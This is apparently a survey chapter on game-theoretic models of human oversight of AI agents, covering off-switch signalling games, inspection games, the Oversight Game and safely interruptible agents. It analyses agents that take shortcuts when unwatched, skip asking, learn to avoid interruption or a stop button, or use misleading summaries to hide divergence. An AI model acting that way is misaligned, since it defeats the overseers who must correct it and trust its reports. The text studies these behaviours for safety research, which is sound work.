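An agent that could choose what the user sees would therefore have an incentive to keep her less informed, even though it shares her payoff. Garber and colleagues compare this to earlier results in which an AI assistant gains by tampering with a person's observations. Giving the agent more information never does harm here, because the user's rule is fixed and the agent faces an ordinary one-person decision.

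### When the user tells the agent what she wants

Sending a message carries no penalty in these games. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, adds one. In this model, only the user has private information, and she begins by sending the agent a list of comparisons between options. For example, a cook might report that she prefers one amount of butter in a risotto to another. The agent uses her comparisons to estimate how her enjoyment varies with the amount, with a margin of uncertainty. It then considers a new recipe, and can use it, keep her current one or let her decide.

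#### What message costs change

Each message carries a penalty proportional to its length. The user has already sent her comparisons by the time the agent chooses, so the penalty for them is the same whatever the agent does next. Deferring requires one more message from her, so it is worthwhile only if her decision is expected to gain more than the penalty for that message. An agent that is certain of her preferences therefore never defers, however rational she is. If messages carried no penalty and she were rational, that agent would be indifferent between deferring and taking the better option itself.

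In the running example at p = 0.01, a rational user's decision gains only 0.4 minutes (24 seconds), even if interrupting takes no time, so the agent should not ask if answering takes her 30 seconds. Her earlier messages can make asking not worthwhile, because each one that makes the agent more confident reduces what it can gain by asking again. If those messages have misled the agent, the time another message takes makes it less likely to discover the mistake.

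Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a user who values the off switch should not penalise messages. That would remove the penalty from the agent's calculation, but the user would still spend time answering. They also describe an agent that does not defer as disabling its off switch, but in the model the agent only chooses without asking her, which is less alarming than resisting an attempt to stop it.

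The user has no reason to lie about her preferences, since the agent uses her message to maximise her payoff. The proof covers a user who reports honestly when she can't tell two options apart. If she makes random errors instead, a misleading message could by chance give a better result in a single round. The paper leaves the repeated case to later work.

#### What changes when she can't rank the options

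A noisily rational user always picks one option, though sometimes the wrong one. Benavoli and colleagues also consider a user who can't distinguish options of nearly equal value and answers "either". Suppose she can't distinguish options that differ by less than 5 minutes, and a clean-up would save 3. If she answers "either", the result could be a saving of 3 minutes or none, and the model deducts a small penalty from both for the imprecision. An agent that already knows the clean-up saves 3 minutes should therefore go ahead without asking.

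If the clean-up saves 10 minutes, she can tell the difference and always answers correctly, so an agent that knows her preferences loses nothing by asking. Random errors, by contrast, leave some chance of a wrong answer however large the difference is. So when messages are free, it matters whether a fallible user can err on any question or only on close calls.

When the agent is uncertain, the value of deferring to this user is a pair of averages instead of a single number. Under a cautious rule, the agent defers only if the lower average is at least as good as its best alternative. A more permissive rule uses the higher average instead, which leads to more deferring. The model provides no basis for preferring either rule.

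Options can also be hard to rank because the user has several aims. A deletion might save time but destroy records she would need to reproduce an old result. The conclusions are practically the same as for a single aim if one option is better for both aims. But if each option is better for one aim, neither ranks above the other, and the model does not determine what the agent should do. Benavoli and colleagues expect agents to defer more often in such cases, because several aims are harder to estimate than one, but they do not test this.

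In 1,000 simulations of the single-aim case, each with 30 error-prone comparisons, an agent that kept only its best estimate of the user's preferences, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Agents that tracked their uncertainty by any of three methods sometimes deferred, and the choice of method made little difference. Even a rough measure of uncertainty therefore seems much better than none.

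### The credible ask

Tong's warehouse example, used earlier to illustrate the interruption threshold, combines private information on both sides with a price for asking. A robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show whether the shelf is sound, which the operator can't see from the floor. She knows how much she values each possible outcome, which the robot does not. Multiplying the probability of each outcome by its value gives the payoff of the retrieval:

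- on a sound shelf, 0.80 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 + 0.05 × 0 = 430;
- on a shelf with a collapsing bracket, 0.70 × (−1000) + 0.20 × (−700) + 0.10 × 0 = −840.

The robot either goes ahead with the retrieval or asks the operator first, and asking carries a penalty of 100. If it asks, the operator can trust it, and the retrieval goes ahead, or she can oversee it, which lets her stop the retrieval for a payoff of 0. Tong adapts this interface from the Oversight Game, a model without private information.

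#### How the harm occurs

The operator puts the probability of a bad shelf at p = 0.30, below the interruption threshold of 430/1270, or about 0.34, derived earlier. If she learns nothing from an ask, she values the retrieval at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she lets it go ahead.

Suppose the shelf is bad. The robot knows this, and also knows that the operator would trust it if it asked. Asking would therefore increase the loss from 840 to 940. The robot does not ask, the stack falls, and the operator suffers a harm that both players would have accepted a loss of 100 to avoid.

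A credible ask prevents this. If the operator and the robot have agreed that it asks only about bad shelves, an ask raises her probability that the shelf is bad from 0.30 to 1, and she stops the retrieval. The next table gives the payoffs for an operator with these values.

| What happens | Sound shelf (70%) | Bad shelf (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot never asks | +430 | −840 | 49 |
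| It asks only about bad shelves, and she stops it | +430 | −100 | 271 |
| It asks about every shelf, and she trusts it | +330 | −940 | −51 |

Asking about every shelf is the worst of the three. As in the file-deletion game, asking every time gives her no information, so she relies on her prior and the robot loses 100 without any benefit.

#### Why the prior drops out

The robot must also allow for an operator with different values, who would want the retrieval to go ahead even on a bad shelf. Let b be the probability that she would want it stopped, which is 0.5 in the example. When the shelf is bad, a credible ask takes 100 for certain and saves 840 with probability b. It is worthwhile if

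840b > 100, that is, if b > 100/840 ≈ 0.12.

Whether the agreement produces a gain does not depend on p, the probability of a bad shelf. The robot asks only when the shelf is bad, so the loss from asking and the avoided harm both arise only then. Averaged over all shelves, the gain is p × (840b − 100), or 0.3 × 320 = 96 in the example. At p = 0.01 it would be only 3.2, but still positive. The operator's threshold of 0.34 no longer matters either, because a credible ask always raises her belief that the shelf is bad above it.

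| | p below 0.34 | p above 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| b below 0.12 | The robot never asks | The robot never asks |
| b above 0.12 | It asks about bad shelves only if she reads an ask as a warning | It asks about bad shelves in either case |

The lower left cell contains the avoidable harm. If overseeing also had a price of 100, the threshold for b would rise to 0.14.

Tong applies the same numbers to a chief executive without technical training who supervises a coding agent. The agent plans to rewrite the login code and discovers a timing bug that the change would expose. If the executive treats the agent's question as routine, she approves the change, and customers have trouble logging in.

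With more than two kinds of shelf or operator, the team optimum specifies which findings make the agent ask and which operators oversee. There are finitely many combinations, and choosing at random never improves on the best of them. The two sets must be chosen together, because what the operator should do after the agent asks depends on which findings make it ask.

#### How selective the asks must be

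In principle, the operator could infer the danger without any agreement. A robot that shares her payoff can only lose by asking about a sound shelf, so if it asks deliberately, the shelf must be bad. This reasoning fails if the robot asks out of habit, or if its sensors sometimes misclassify a sound shelf as bad.

Suppose that it asks about every bad shelf and also about a share f of the sound ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a bad shelf after an ask are p to (1 − p)f. The operator should stop the retrieval if these odds exceed 430 to 840, which means that f must be below

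[p/(1 − p)] × (840/430).

| Probability of a bad shelf | Largest share of sound shelves the robot can ask about |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 84% |
| 0.10 | 22% |
| 0.05 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 2% |

In the warehouse example, the operator is already so close to her threshold that an ask from even a very indiscriminate robot could change her decision. When hazards are rare, a few false alarms are enough to justify ignoring an ask. The prior is therefore irrelevant only if the robot never raises a false alarm. Tong recommends interfaces that make asks credible or scarce, and the table shows roughly how scarce they would have to be. An operator who could inspect the shelf after an ask, instead of only trusting the robot or stopping it, would tolerate more false alarms.

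### What repetition changes

An operator who ignores the robot's asks may still learn from accidents. Tong considers repeated rounds in which the robot's fast retrievals are either always safe or always hazardous, and the operator updates p after each result.

#### Learning by letting things go wrong

In the warehouse this takes a single round. A hazardous retrieval topples the stack or drops the item 90% of the time and a safe one never does, so either accident raises p to 1. In the other 10% of hazardous retrievals, the pick looks normal at first and the shelf becomes unstable later. This delayed instability is twice as likely when retrievals are hazardous as when they are safe, so it raises p from 0.30 to 0.46, which is also above the threshold. She learns quickly, but loses 840 on average.

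Learning is slower if both types can produce every outcome. In that case Tong measures belief by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because independent pieces of evidence then simply add up. Let L be the distance from the operator's starting log-odds to her threshold, η the average evidence per round when the action is harmful, and M the most that a single round can add. The expected number of rounds until she crosses the threshold lies between

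L/η and (L + M)/η.

The lower limit is the distance divided by the average step, and the extra M allows for overshooting on the last step.

Suppose customers complain after 30% of the coding agent's harmful changes and 10% of its harmless ones, and the executive has the same threshold as the warehouse operator. If she starts at p = 0.05, then L ≈ 2.27, η ≈ 0.15 and M ≈ 1.10, and she needs on average between 15 and 22 harmful changes before she starts to oversee the agent. If she starts at 0.30, she needs between about 1 and 8. She will eventually cross the threshold, but the agent knew of the problem before it made the first change.

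#### Paying to be believed later

The robot can speed this up by asking even though the operator will trust it this time. Tong assumes she decides whether she is willing to oversee before she sees the ask, so it affects her decisions only from the next round. If the robot asks only when retrievals are hazardous, one ask raises her p to 1. The current retrieval still goes wrong, but she stops all the later ones.

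Tong compares a robot that asks in every round with one that never asks, on the assumption that retrievals are hazardous. A payoff one round later counts γ times as much, with γ between 0 and 1. The asking robot pays 100 per round from now on and, with probability b, saves 840 per round from the next round on. Asking is therefore better if

840bγ > 100, that is, if b > 0.12/γ.

At γ = 0.9 the threshold is about 0.13, higher than in a single round with a credible ask, because the robot accepts a loss now for a benefit that begins later. At b = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the total gain over all rounds is (378 − 100)/0.1 = 2,780.

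This comparison favours asking in one way but disadvantages it in another, because the robot keeps asking even if the operator knows of the hazard and still lets every retrieval through. If the robot went back to acting without asking once she had let a known hazard through, it would waste only two asks on her. At γ = 0.9, asking would then be worthwhile for any b above about 0.03.

However, a robot that never asks is a poor baseline if the operator is learning from results. In the warehouse, one accident takes her past the threshold. The robot could act without asking in the first round and start asking in the second, which would save the first 100. Asking early there has no advantage over waiting for the accident, since she would not react in time. It is much more useful for the coding agent, because the executive might otherwise approve 15 or more harmful changes first. Tong leaves open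 how the two ways of learning compare in general and which policy is best over many rounds.

### What the simplifications leave out

Tong obtains exact thresholds by assuming that the physical situation resets each round and only beliefs carry over. A toppled stack doesn't block the aisle the next day, and a bad change to the login code doesn't make the next change harder. The model therefore leaves out irreversible damage, where learning by accident is least acceptable. A shutdown also lasts only one round, so the model doesn't cover an agent that might resist being stopped for good.

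The thresholds also assume that the operator's values are independent of the state of the shelf, which is doubtful in software. A user who keeps old files because she often needs them is likely to have more scripts that depend on them, so a finding that a deletion is more dangerous also suggests that she is more likely to object. Tong leaves such correlations open.

The operator in the example can only approve or stop the retrieval. The general model also lets her choose another action, such as a slower grasp, but the simple threshold for b does not cover that case.

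The fixed cost of 100 is also a simplification, because in practice the cost of a question depends on what else needs the user's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents whose questions wait for the same person. An agent that lacks some information can search for it, ask, or continue with work that does not depend on it. Once that other work is finished, two thresholds on the number of failed searches determine whether it should search again or ask. Having more independent work can lead an agent to ask sooner, which increases the demand on the person answering. In the warehouse, with b = 0.5, a credible ask saves 420 on average. If a long queue raised the cost of asking above 420 through waiting and distraction, the robot should stop warning the user and go ahead even with a retrieval that it knew to be hazardous.

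## What changes when the agent's goals differ from the user's

In the games so far, the user and the agent have received the same payoff, so bad results came from missing information, mistakes or poor coordination. But a coding agent whose training rewarded finished tasks may score best by taking a shortcut that the user would reject. Inspection still catches such actions, and it also makes them rarer if the agent's behaviour depends on how often the user inspects.

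### The inspection game

The standard model of this situation is the *inspection game*, in which an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who gains by breaking a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the model to 1960s arms control analysis and surveys later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance.

In the running example, suppose the agent can either work out which files are unused and delete only those, or take a shortcut and delete the whole folder, which the user would not want. She decides whether to inspect before she knows which option it has chosen. The agent gains 3 if it deletes the whole folder and she doesn't see it, loses 9 if she stops it, and gets 0 if it deletes only the unused files. The table gives the user's payoff in minutes, then the agent's.

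| | Agent does what she wants | Agent diverges |
|---|---|---|
| User inspects | +9, 0 | −3, −9 |
| User does not inspect | +10, 0 | −40, +3 |

In the only equilibrium, the user and the agent both randomise, because with any pair of fixed choices one of them would do better by switching. If the user never inspects, the agent diverges. If the agent diverges, she should inspect, and then the agent should behave. But if it always behaves, inspecting wastes a minute each time, so she should stop. Each will randomise only if its two options are equally good.

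Let x be the probability that the user inspects and p the probability that the agent diverges. Diverging is worth 3(1 − x) − 9x = 3 − 12x to the agent, and behaving is worth 0. These are equal at x = 0.25. For the user, inspecting is worth 9(1 − p) − 3p = 9 − 12p, and not inspecting is worth 10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p. These are equal at p = 1/38, or about 2.6%. In equilibrium, she inspects 25% of deletions and the agent diverges in 2.6% of them. Her average payoff is 8.68 minutes per deletion, and the agent's is 0.

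This value of p, 1/38, is also the lower limit of the inspection region derived earlier for a fixed p. Here p depends on her policy and settles at that limit. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) presents a general form of the game in which, again, both sides randomise in the only equilibrium, so some violations always remain.

#### Why greater harm lowers divergence

Each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs, which has some odd consequences.

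| Change to the example | User inspects | Agent diverges | User's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 2.6% | 8.68 |
| Missed divergence loses the user 400 minutes, not 40 | 25% | 0.25% | 8.97 |
| Inspecting takes half a minute | 25% | 1.3% | 9.34 |
| The agent loses 27 when stopped, not 9 | 10% | 2.6% | 8.68 |
| The agent gains 6 from an unseen divergence, not 3 | 40% | 2.6% | 8.68 |

When the harm rises to 400 minutes, the user would inspect everything if the chance of divergence stayed at 2.6%, and the agent would then stop diverging. The two settle only when divergence is so rare that inspecting is again barely worthwhile. Her inspection rate doesn't change, because it is the rate that makes the agent indifferent between diverging and not, and the agent's gain and loss are the same as before. She ends up slightly better off, even though each missed divergence is ten times as bad.

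In equilibrium, a harsher penalty for the agent lets the user inspect less but doesn't change how often the agent diverges. This result assumes that both sides have adjusted to the new penalty. If a developer tripled the penalty and the user kept inspecting a quarter of deletions out of habit, the agent would do best never to diverge.

### Committing to an inspection rate

The user can do better by fixing her inspection rate in advance and telling the agent what it is. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, calls this "inspector leadership" and credits the idea to Maschler (1966). It is a Stackelberg game in which the inspector moves first. If the user commits to inspecting slightly more than 25% of deletions, the agent loses more than it gains on average by diverging, so it never diverges. Her payoff is then about 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 10 = 9.75 minutes, compared with 8.68 without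 the commitment, and the agent still gets 0.

| Share of deletions inspected | Agent's best response | User's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Diverge | −40 |
| 24% | Diverge | −31.1 |
| 26% | Behave | 9.74 |
| 50% | Behave | 9.5 |
| 100% | Behave | 9 |

In practice she would not know the agent's gain and loss exactly, but the table shows that inspecting too much is safer than inspecting too little. Inspecting half of the deletions instead of 26% takes her an extra quarter of a minute per deletion, whereas inspecting just under 25% is disastrous. A harsher penalty also helps her when she commits to an inspection rate, unlike in the equilibrium without commitment. If the agent's loss is 27, she needs to inspect only a little over 10% of deletions and averages about 9.9.

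The promise to inspect is hard to keep because, if it works, the user never finds anything and every inspection looks like a waste of time. In Maschler's version, whether to inspect is settled by a roulette wheel, with odds that the other side can verify. A developer could get the same effect with software that pauses the agent at a random 30% of deletions and doesn't resume until someone has read the list.

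#### False alarms and limited time

The user has to inspect more often if her inspections are imperfect. If an inspection catches 80% of divergences but wrongly flags 10% of good deletions, and the agent loses 9 whenever she stops it, then at an inspection rate of x, diverging is worth 3 − 9.6x to the agent and behaving is worth −0.9x. She now has to inspect more than 34% of deletions to make behaving the better choice, partly because she misses some divergences and partly because the agent is sometimes stopped even when it behaves. Her average payoff falls to about 9.2. A chapter called *Inspector Leadership* (2009) notes that both players benefit from avoiding false alarms, so their interests are not completely opposed.

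False alarms also make the promise harder to keep. If the agent always behaves, every alarm is false, and she loses 12 minutes each time she acts on one. But if she ignored alarms, inspection would no longer deter misbehaviour. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) study inspections in which the inspector announces the procedure beforehand and false alarms are possible. They find that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party complies.

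The user may also have time for only a few inspections. Von Stengel analyses a game in which the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods, the other side can see when she uses one, and the game ends if she catches a violation. Suppose the user can inspect one of three deletions. For this agent, his formula has her inspect the first with probability 1/6. If she has not used her inspection by the second, she inspects that one with probability 1/5, and if she still has it at the third, she always uses it. If she commits to this plan, the agent behaves until she has used her inspection and then diverges. The agent therefore diverges a third of the time, when she inspects the first or second deletion.

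If the agent could not tell whether the user had inspected a deletion, she could pick one of the three at random to inspect. Each would then have a 33% chance of inspection, above the required 25%, so the agent would never diverge. A user with little time therefore has a reason to hide her inspections, perhaps by making the agent pause for the same length of time at every deletion.

### What a gain or a penalty means for a trained agent

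A passenger who dodges a fare risks a fine, but a coding agent loses no money when a user stops it, so the values 3 and −9 need another interpretation.

During training, the payoffs can be actual scores. In reinforcement learning, a program scores what the agent does and adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. If the shortcut scores 3 more than the careful method when nobody inspects the run, and a stopped run scores −9, the calculation above shows which behaviour training will favour. The relevant inspection rate is the one during training.

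After training, the numbers describe the agent's disposition. If the agent no longer learns from its runs, stopping it on Tuesday doesn't affect what it does on Wednesday. A user who starts inspecting 26% of deletions instead of 10% changes the agent's behaviour only if it responds to signs of supervision, such as a note in a settings file that someone reviews a quarter of its deletions. Otherwise p is fixed from the user's point of view, and the decision model applies again.

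Developers can also replace agents that users often have to stop. This selection across versions fits Osborne's description of equilibrium as a pattern that emerges in a population over time, but it is probably too slow to help someone supervising a single agent now.

The required inspection rate depends only on the ratio of the agent's gain to its loss, so the units don't matter. A developer could estimate this ratio by testing an agent at several announced inspection rates. If divergence drops sharply at around 25%, the agent is behaving as if being stopped were three times as bad as an unseen divergence is good. If divergence doesn't drop at any of these rates, inspection isn't deterring the agent.

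A penalty for being stopped may also lead the agent to make divergence harder to see, since it can avoid the penalty that way as well as by behaving. Avenhaus and colleagues treat the verification of data as a game because someone who wants to conceal a violation can manipulate the data the inspector relies on. If a misleading summary cut the user's hit rate to 20%, diverging would be worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 9 = 0.6 to the agent even if she inspected every deletion. More frequent inspection could not deter the agent, but a better view of the files might.

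### When a more reliable agent makes people less attentive

The user's incentives can also be the problem. For example, an employee may review the agent's work while her employer bears most of the damage from any errors she misses.

Suppose that a missed divergence loses the company 400 minutes, of which the reviewer feels only 40, and that the agent does not react to inspection. If 3% of deletions are divergent, which is above her limit of 2.6%, she inspects them all, and the company gains an average of 8.6 minutes per deletion. If developers improve the agent until only 1% are divergent, she stops inspecting, and the company's average gain falls to 5.9 minutes because the remaining divergences are missed.

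Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, analyse a more general version by adapting a model from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). The model distinguishes the right to decide from influence over the decision. A boss with the right to decide may follow a subordinate who knows more. Similarly, a user who approves requests without reading them has the right to stop the agent but leaves the decision to it.

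In the version with AI, a company wants to choose a good project. The AI finds the company's favourite with probability E. A human employee can also investigate, and learns what the projects are worth with probability e, which rises with her effort. The company gets B from its own favourite project and αB from hers. She gets b from hers and βb from the company's. α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how closely their interests match. The AI has the company's goals, so the conflict is between the company and the employee.

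If the AI has the final say, the human's work matters only when the AI has found nothing. A little more effort then brings a benefit of (1 − E)b, and she works until more effort is no longer worth it to her. If she has the final say, the benefit is (1 − Eβ)b, so she works at least as hard as when the AI decides. In both cases she works less when the AI is more reliable, which Athey and colleagues compare to falling asleep at the wheel.

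For example, suppose effort e lowers her payoff by e²/2, and b = B = 1. When the AI has the final say, her effort is 1 − E and the company's payoff is E + α(1 − E)². The table uses α = 0.8.

| AI's reliability (E) | Employee's chance of learning the payoffs (e) | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

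An AI that succeeds three times out of four is no better for the company than having no AI, and a less reliable one is worse than having none. Athey and colleagues conclude that a company may prefer an AI that is less reliable than it could be. When the employee has the final say, the company may even want an AI biased towards projects she dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid depending on it. These conclusions hold only if the AI's reliability strongly affects her effort. If the effect is weak, or if her interests are far from the company's, a more reliable AI is always better for the company.

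They also depend on the company ignoring the cost of her effort. A user who supervises her own agent bears both that cost and the damage. With α = β = 1, her payoff when the AI has the final say is E + (1 − E)²/2, which rises steadily from 0.5 to 1 as E increases. She too gives less attention to a better agent, but she is right to do so if she knows how reliable it is. Reduced attention is therefore a sign of a problem only if someone else bears the damage or the user overestimates the agent.

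### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the source of Tong's interface, lets the AI choose whether to involve the human, unlike Athey and colleagues' model. It leaves a trained agent unchanged and adds a layer that controls when a human reviews the agent's actions. At each step the agent proposes an action. The layer then chooses *play* (go ahead) or *ask*, while the human, without seeing that choice, chooses *trust* or *oversee*.

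| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human approves it, replaces it or shuts the agent down |

The top right cell matters most because the human cannot override an agent that plays, however closely she is watching. Overman and Bayati exclude overrides to represent settings where forcing an intervention is infeasible or too expensive, and to isolate the agent's incentive to defer. In the inspection game, by contrast, the user can look whenever she likes. Under Overman and Bayati's interface, an agent that gained 3 from every unseen divergence would never ask, and no amount of oversight would deter it.

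#### Potential games

Overman and Bayati's main result applies to *potential games*. These games have a single function, the potential, and whenever either player alone changes its policy, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Each player's payoff is therefore the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the other player's policy. Every game with a common payoff is a potential game, with the common payoff as the potential and remainders of zero.

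They also need the *ask-burden assumption*, that the human's remainder does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. In other words, she gets no private benefit from being asked. Under these two conditions, they prove that if the agent does at least as well by playing as by asking in some situation, switching to playing can't make the human worse off.

The proof takes two steps. The agent's remainder depends only on the human's policy, which stays the same, so if switching does not lower the agent's payoff, it does not lower the potential either. The change in the human's payoff is the change in the potential plus the change in her remainder. Neither change is negative, so her payoff does not fall. The same argument covers a series of such switches, as long as none of them lowers the agent's payoff.

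To see why the second condition matters, suppose being asked is worth 2 minutes to the user because it keeps her informed, but the agent does not count this benefit. Skipping an ask on a safe deletion raises the potential by 1 minute, so the agent skips it, and she ends up 1 minute worse off.

The first condition is more restrictive, and the inspection game violates it. If the agent is behaving and the user isn't inspecting, the agent gains 3 by diverging. The user then gains 37 by inspecting, the agent gains 9 by behaving again, and the user gains 1 by no longer inspecting. Both are now back where they started, but a potential would have to be 50 higher than it was at the start, which is impossible. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an agent that has an incentive to diverge whenever the user isn't inspecting.

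Overman and Bayati describe one way to satisfy the ask-burden assumption without a common payoff. It requires that the human can only trust the agent or shut it down, that only she bears the cost of asking, and that she values each proposed action at least as highly as the agent does. The last requirement excludes the cases a user would worry about most, such as a deletion worth +3 to the agent and −40 to her.

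#### When rewards differ slightly

A weaker guarantee covers players whose rewards are nearly the same. Suppose that each player's reward at every step is a shared amount plus a private amount of at most κ in either direction, with γ discounting later rewards as before. If the agent does not lose by switching from asking to playing, the human loses at most

4κ/(1 − γ).

Over the whole game, the private amounts can add up to at most κ + κγ + κγ² + … = κ/(1 − γ). The agent's value for each policy can therefore differ from the shared value by this much, so when it switches between two policies, the shared value can fall by up to 2κ/(1 − γ) without leaving the agent worse off. The human's private amounts can add up to another 2κ/(1 − γ) to this loss.

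For long tasks this limit is very loose. In one of their experiments the private costs are at most 0.5. At γ = 0.99, the value they use to train the underlying agent, the limit is 200. The penalty for an unsafe action is 50, so the guarantee would allow a loss equal to the penalty for four unsafe actions. The limit is uninformative for the deletion even in a single round, where γ = 0. The two players' payoffs from an unseen divergence differ by 43, so κ is at least 21.5 and the limit is at least 86 minutes, which is more than the user could lose.

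#### The shared reward and its bad equilibrium

In most of their experiments, Overman and Bayati give both players the same reward, which subtracts penalties for each unsafe action, each ask and each act of oversight. They prove that, if at least one pair of policies is completely safe, the safe pair with the lowest oversight penalty is stable, meaning neither player can lower that penalty alone without making the pair unsafe.

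A large enough penalty can replace the requirement that players consider only safe policies. If every unsafe pair of policies leads to an unsafe action with probability at least η, their condition is that the penalty must exceed

(cost of asking + cost of overseeing)/((1 − γ)η).

With γ = 0.99 and the costs of 0.1 each from the first experiment, the penalty must exceed 20/η, so the paper's penalty of 50 is large enough only if η is above 40%. The proof also counts a late violation in full, although the players discount it, so the true requirement is stricter. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training can succeed even when it isn't met.

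The game also has a bad equilibrium in which the human always trusts and the agent always plays, however dangerous the actions are. Neither player gains by switching alone, since asking and oversight each carry a penalty. This resembles the earlier equilibrium in which the user approves every request unread. Overman and Bayati use a learning method that is proven to reach an approximate equilibrium in potential games, but the proof does not establish which one. Experiments are needed to check whether it reaches the safe one.

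#### The gridworld experiment

The first experiment uses a 10 × 12 grid of dirt paths and grass. Overman and Bayati trained an agent to reach a goal by the quickest route, then added lava at three places along it. Without retraining, the agent would walk through all three. They then trained the two players, with the agent choosing between play and ask and the overseer between trust and oversee. If the agent asked and the overseer chose to oversee, the program picked a random action that avoided the lava, to represent a human who recognises danger but doesn't know the way.

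The penalty was 0.1 for asking or overseeing and 50 for stepping into lava. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. Both players intervened in about half of the steps at first, but in only 28.2% by the end, mostly near the lava.

In a second version, the agent was penalised 0.05 each time it asked, and the overseer 0.5 for each act of oversight. Violations again fell to zero. The agent asked in about 40% of steps and the overseer responded in about 32%, so in at least 8% of steps the agent asked and got no response. The result was much better than one would expect from the limit of 200, presumably because the players still shared the large penalty for lava.

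#### The experiment with language models

The second experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants use tools such as email and payment services. Claude Opus 4.5 converted each scenario into a sequence of about ten states, about two of them risky, and estimated the chance of harm. Both players were copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters. Overman and Bayati fine-tuned the copies separately on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30.

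In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to give her party guests access to a smart lock from 8 p.m. The assistant might admit the wrong people (an 80% chance, with a penalty of 40) or grant access that never expires (a 75% chance, with the same penalty). Asking and overseeing each reduce the reward by 3, and completing the task adds 30. If nobody intervenes, the expected reward is 30 − 32 − 30 = −32. If both players intervene at every step, it is about −18.

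The best of the three strategies is to intervene only at the two risky steps. Overman and Bayati put its value at about 21, but their figure leaves out half of the interaction costs and the 30% chance that the overseer halts the task at the first risky step. Including both lowers the value to between about 10 and 13 but doesn't change how the strategies rank.

| | Risky states | Safe states |
|---|---|---|
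| Agent asks, early in training | about 85% | 40–50% |
| Agent asks, after training | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| Overseer responds, after training | 99.8% | 2.7% |

Averaged over ten runs, the reward on the test scenarios rose from about −20 to +8.4. The runs differed most in how often the agent asked unnecessarily, and one agent still asked in 19.3% of safe states.

The high starting rates help explain why training avoided the equilibrium in which nobody intervenes. At the first risky step in the smart-lock scenario, asking carries a penalty of 3 and can prevent an expected loss of 32. Ignoring the value lost when the overseer halts the task, asking is worthwhile if the overseer responds more than about 9% of the time. At the starting rate of 85%, both players already had a strong reason to keep asking and responding.

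The prompts account for much of this early success. They included instructions for the agent to ask when a task was ambiguous, risky or irreversible, and similar advice for the overseer. Some state descriptions also contained clues to the problem, such as a mention that the user had given no end time. Training mostly added restraint in safe states. No human took part in either experiment, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work. A real overseer might respond to fewer than 99.8% of justified requests, and the agent would then have less reason to send them.

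### How interruptions change what an agent learns

The agent in the Oversight Game is supposed to learn from oversight, but in other settings such learning is an unwanted side effect. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it receives nothing. Carrying boxes then earns 0.5 on average, ignoring the time it takes to go outside, so the robot learns to stay in and sort, even though the person intervened only to keep it dry.

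An agent that learns in this way might also learn to disable its stop button. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) describes the aim as an agent that does not learn to avoid interruptions, and treats this as one part of corrigibility. Orseau and Armstrong define a *safely interruptible* agent roughly as one that eventually learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. In their method, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's choice of action instead of appearing to it as an event in the world. They also keep the probability of interruption below 1 and raise it only gradually, so that the agent can still explore situations in which people tend to stop it.

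#### Two learning rules

Whether an agent learns to avoid interruption depends on its learning rule. Suppose an agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, or earn 1 per step by going through a second state where an operator sometimes forces it to take an action worth 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and going through the second state is worth 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.75 if the operator intervenes at least half the time. An agent that includes the interruptions when it estimates these values will therefore stay where it is and never be interrupted.

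*Q-learning*, a standard method, values an action by its reward plus the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes that next action. Forced actions therefore don't bias its estimates, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible. *Sarsa*, a similar method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if it was forced. Its estimates therefore include the effect of interruptions, and it learns to avoid the state where they happen. Updating Sarsa with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, instead of the forced one, fixes this.

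Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly without first estimating the value of each action, can easily be made safely interruptible. Overman and Bayati train their players with a method of this kind. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions. An agent that will be switched off at 2 a.m. should not resist, but it should plan for the interruption, for example by not starting a database migration at 1:55 a.m.

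#### Deterrence and indifference

Safe interruptibility conflicts with the logic of the inspection game, in which the user relies on the agent's loss of 9 to discourage divergence. An agent that learns as if interruptions never happened has no reason to avoid the stop button, but the prospect of being stopped doesn't discourage it from diverging either.

Orseau and Armstrong avoid this conflict by assuming that the designer has given the agent a correct reward function, so interruptions only protect it from accidents and mistakes it makes while learning. If the reward function counts an unseen divergent deletion as a gain of 3, a safely interruptible agent will keep attempting such deletions, however often the user stops it. Inspection can then catch the attempts but can't make them rarer, so a decision model again describes the user's choice.

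## Fitting a model of interruption to recorded behaviour

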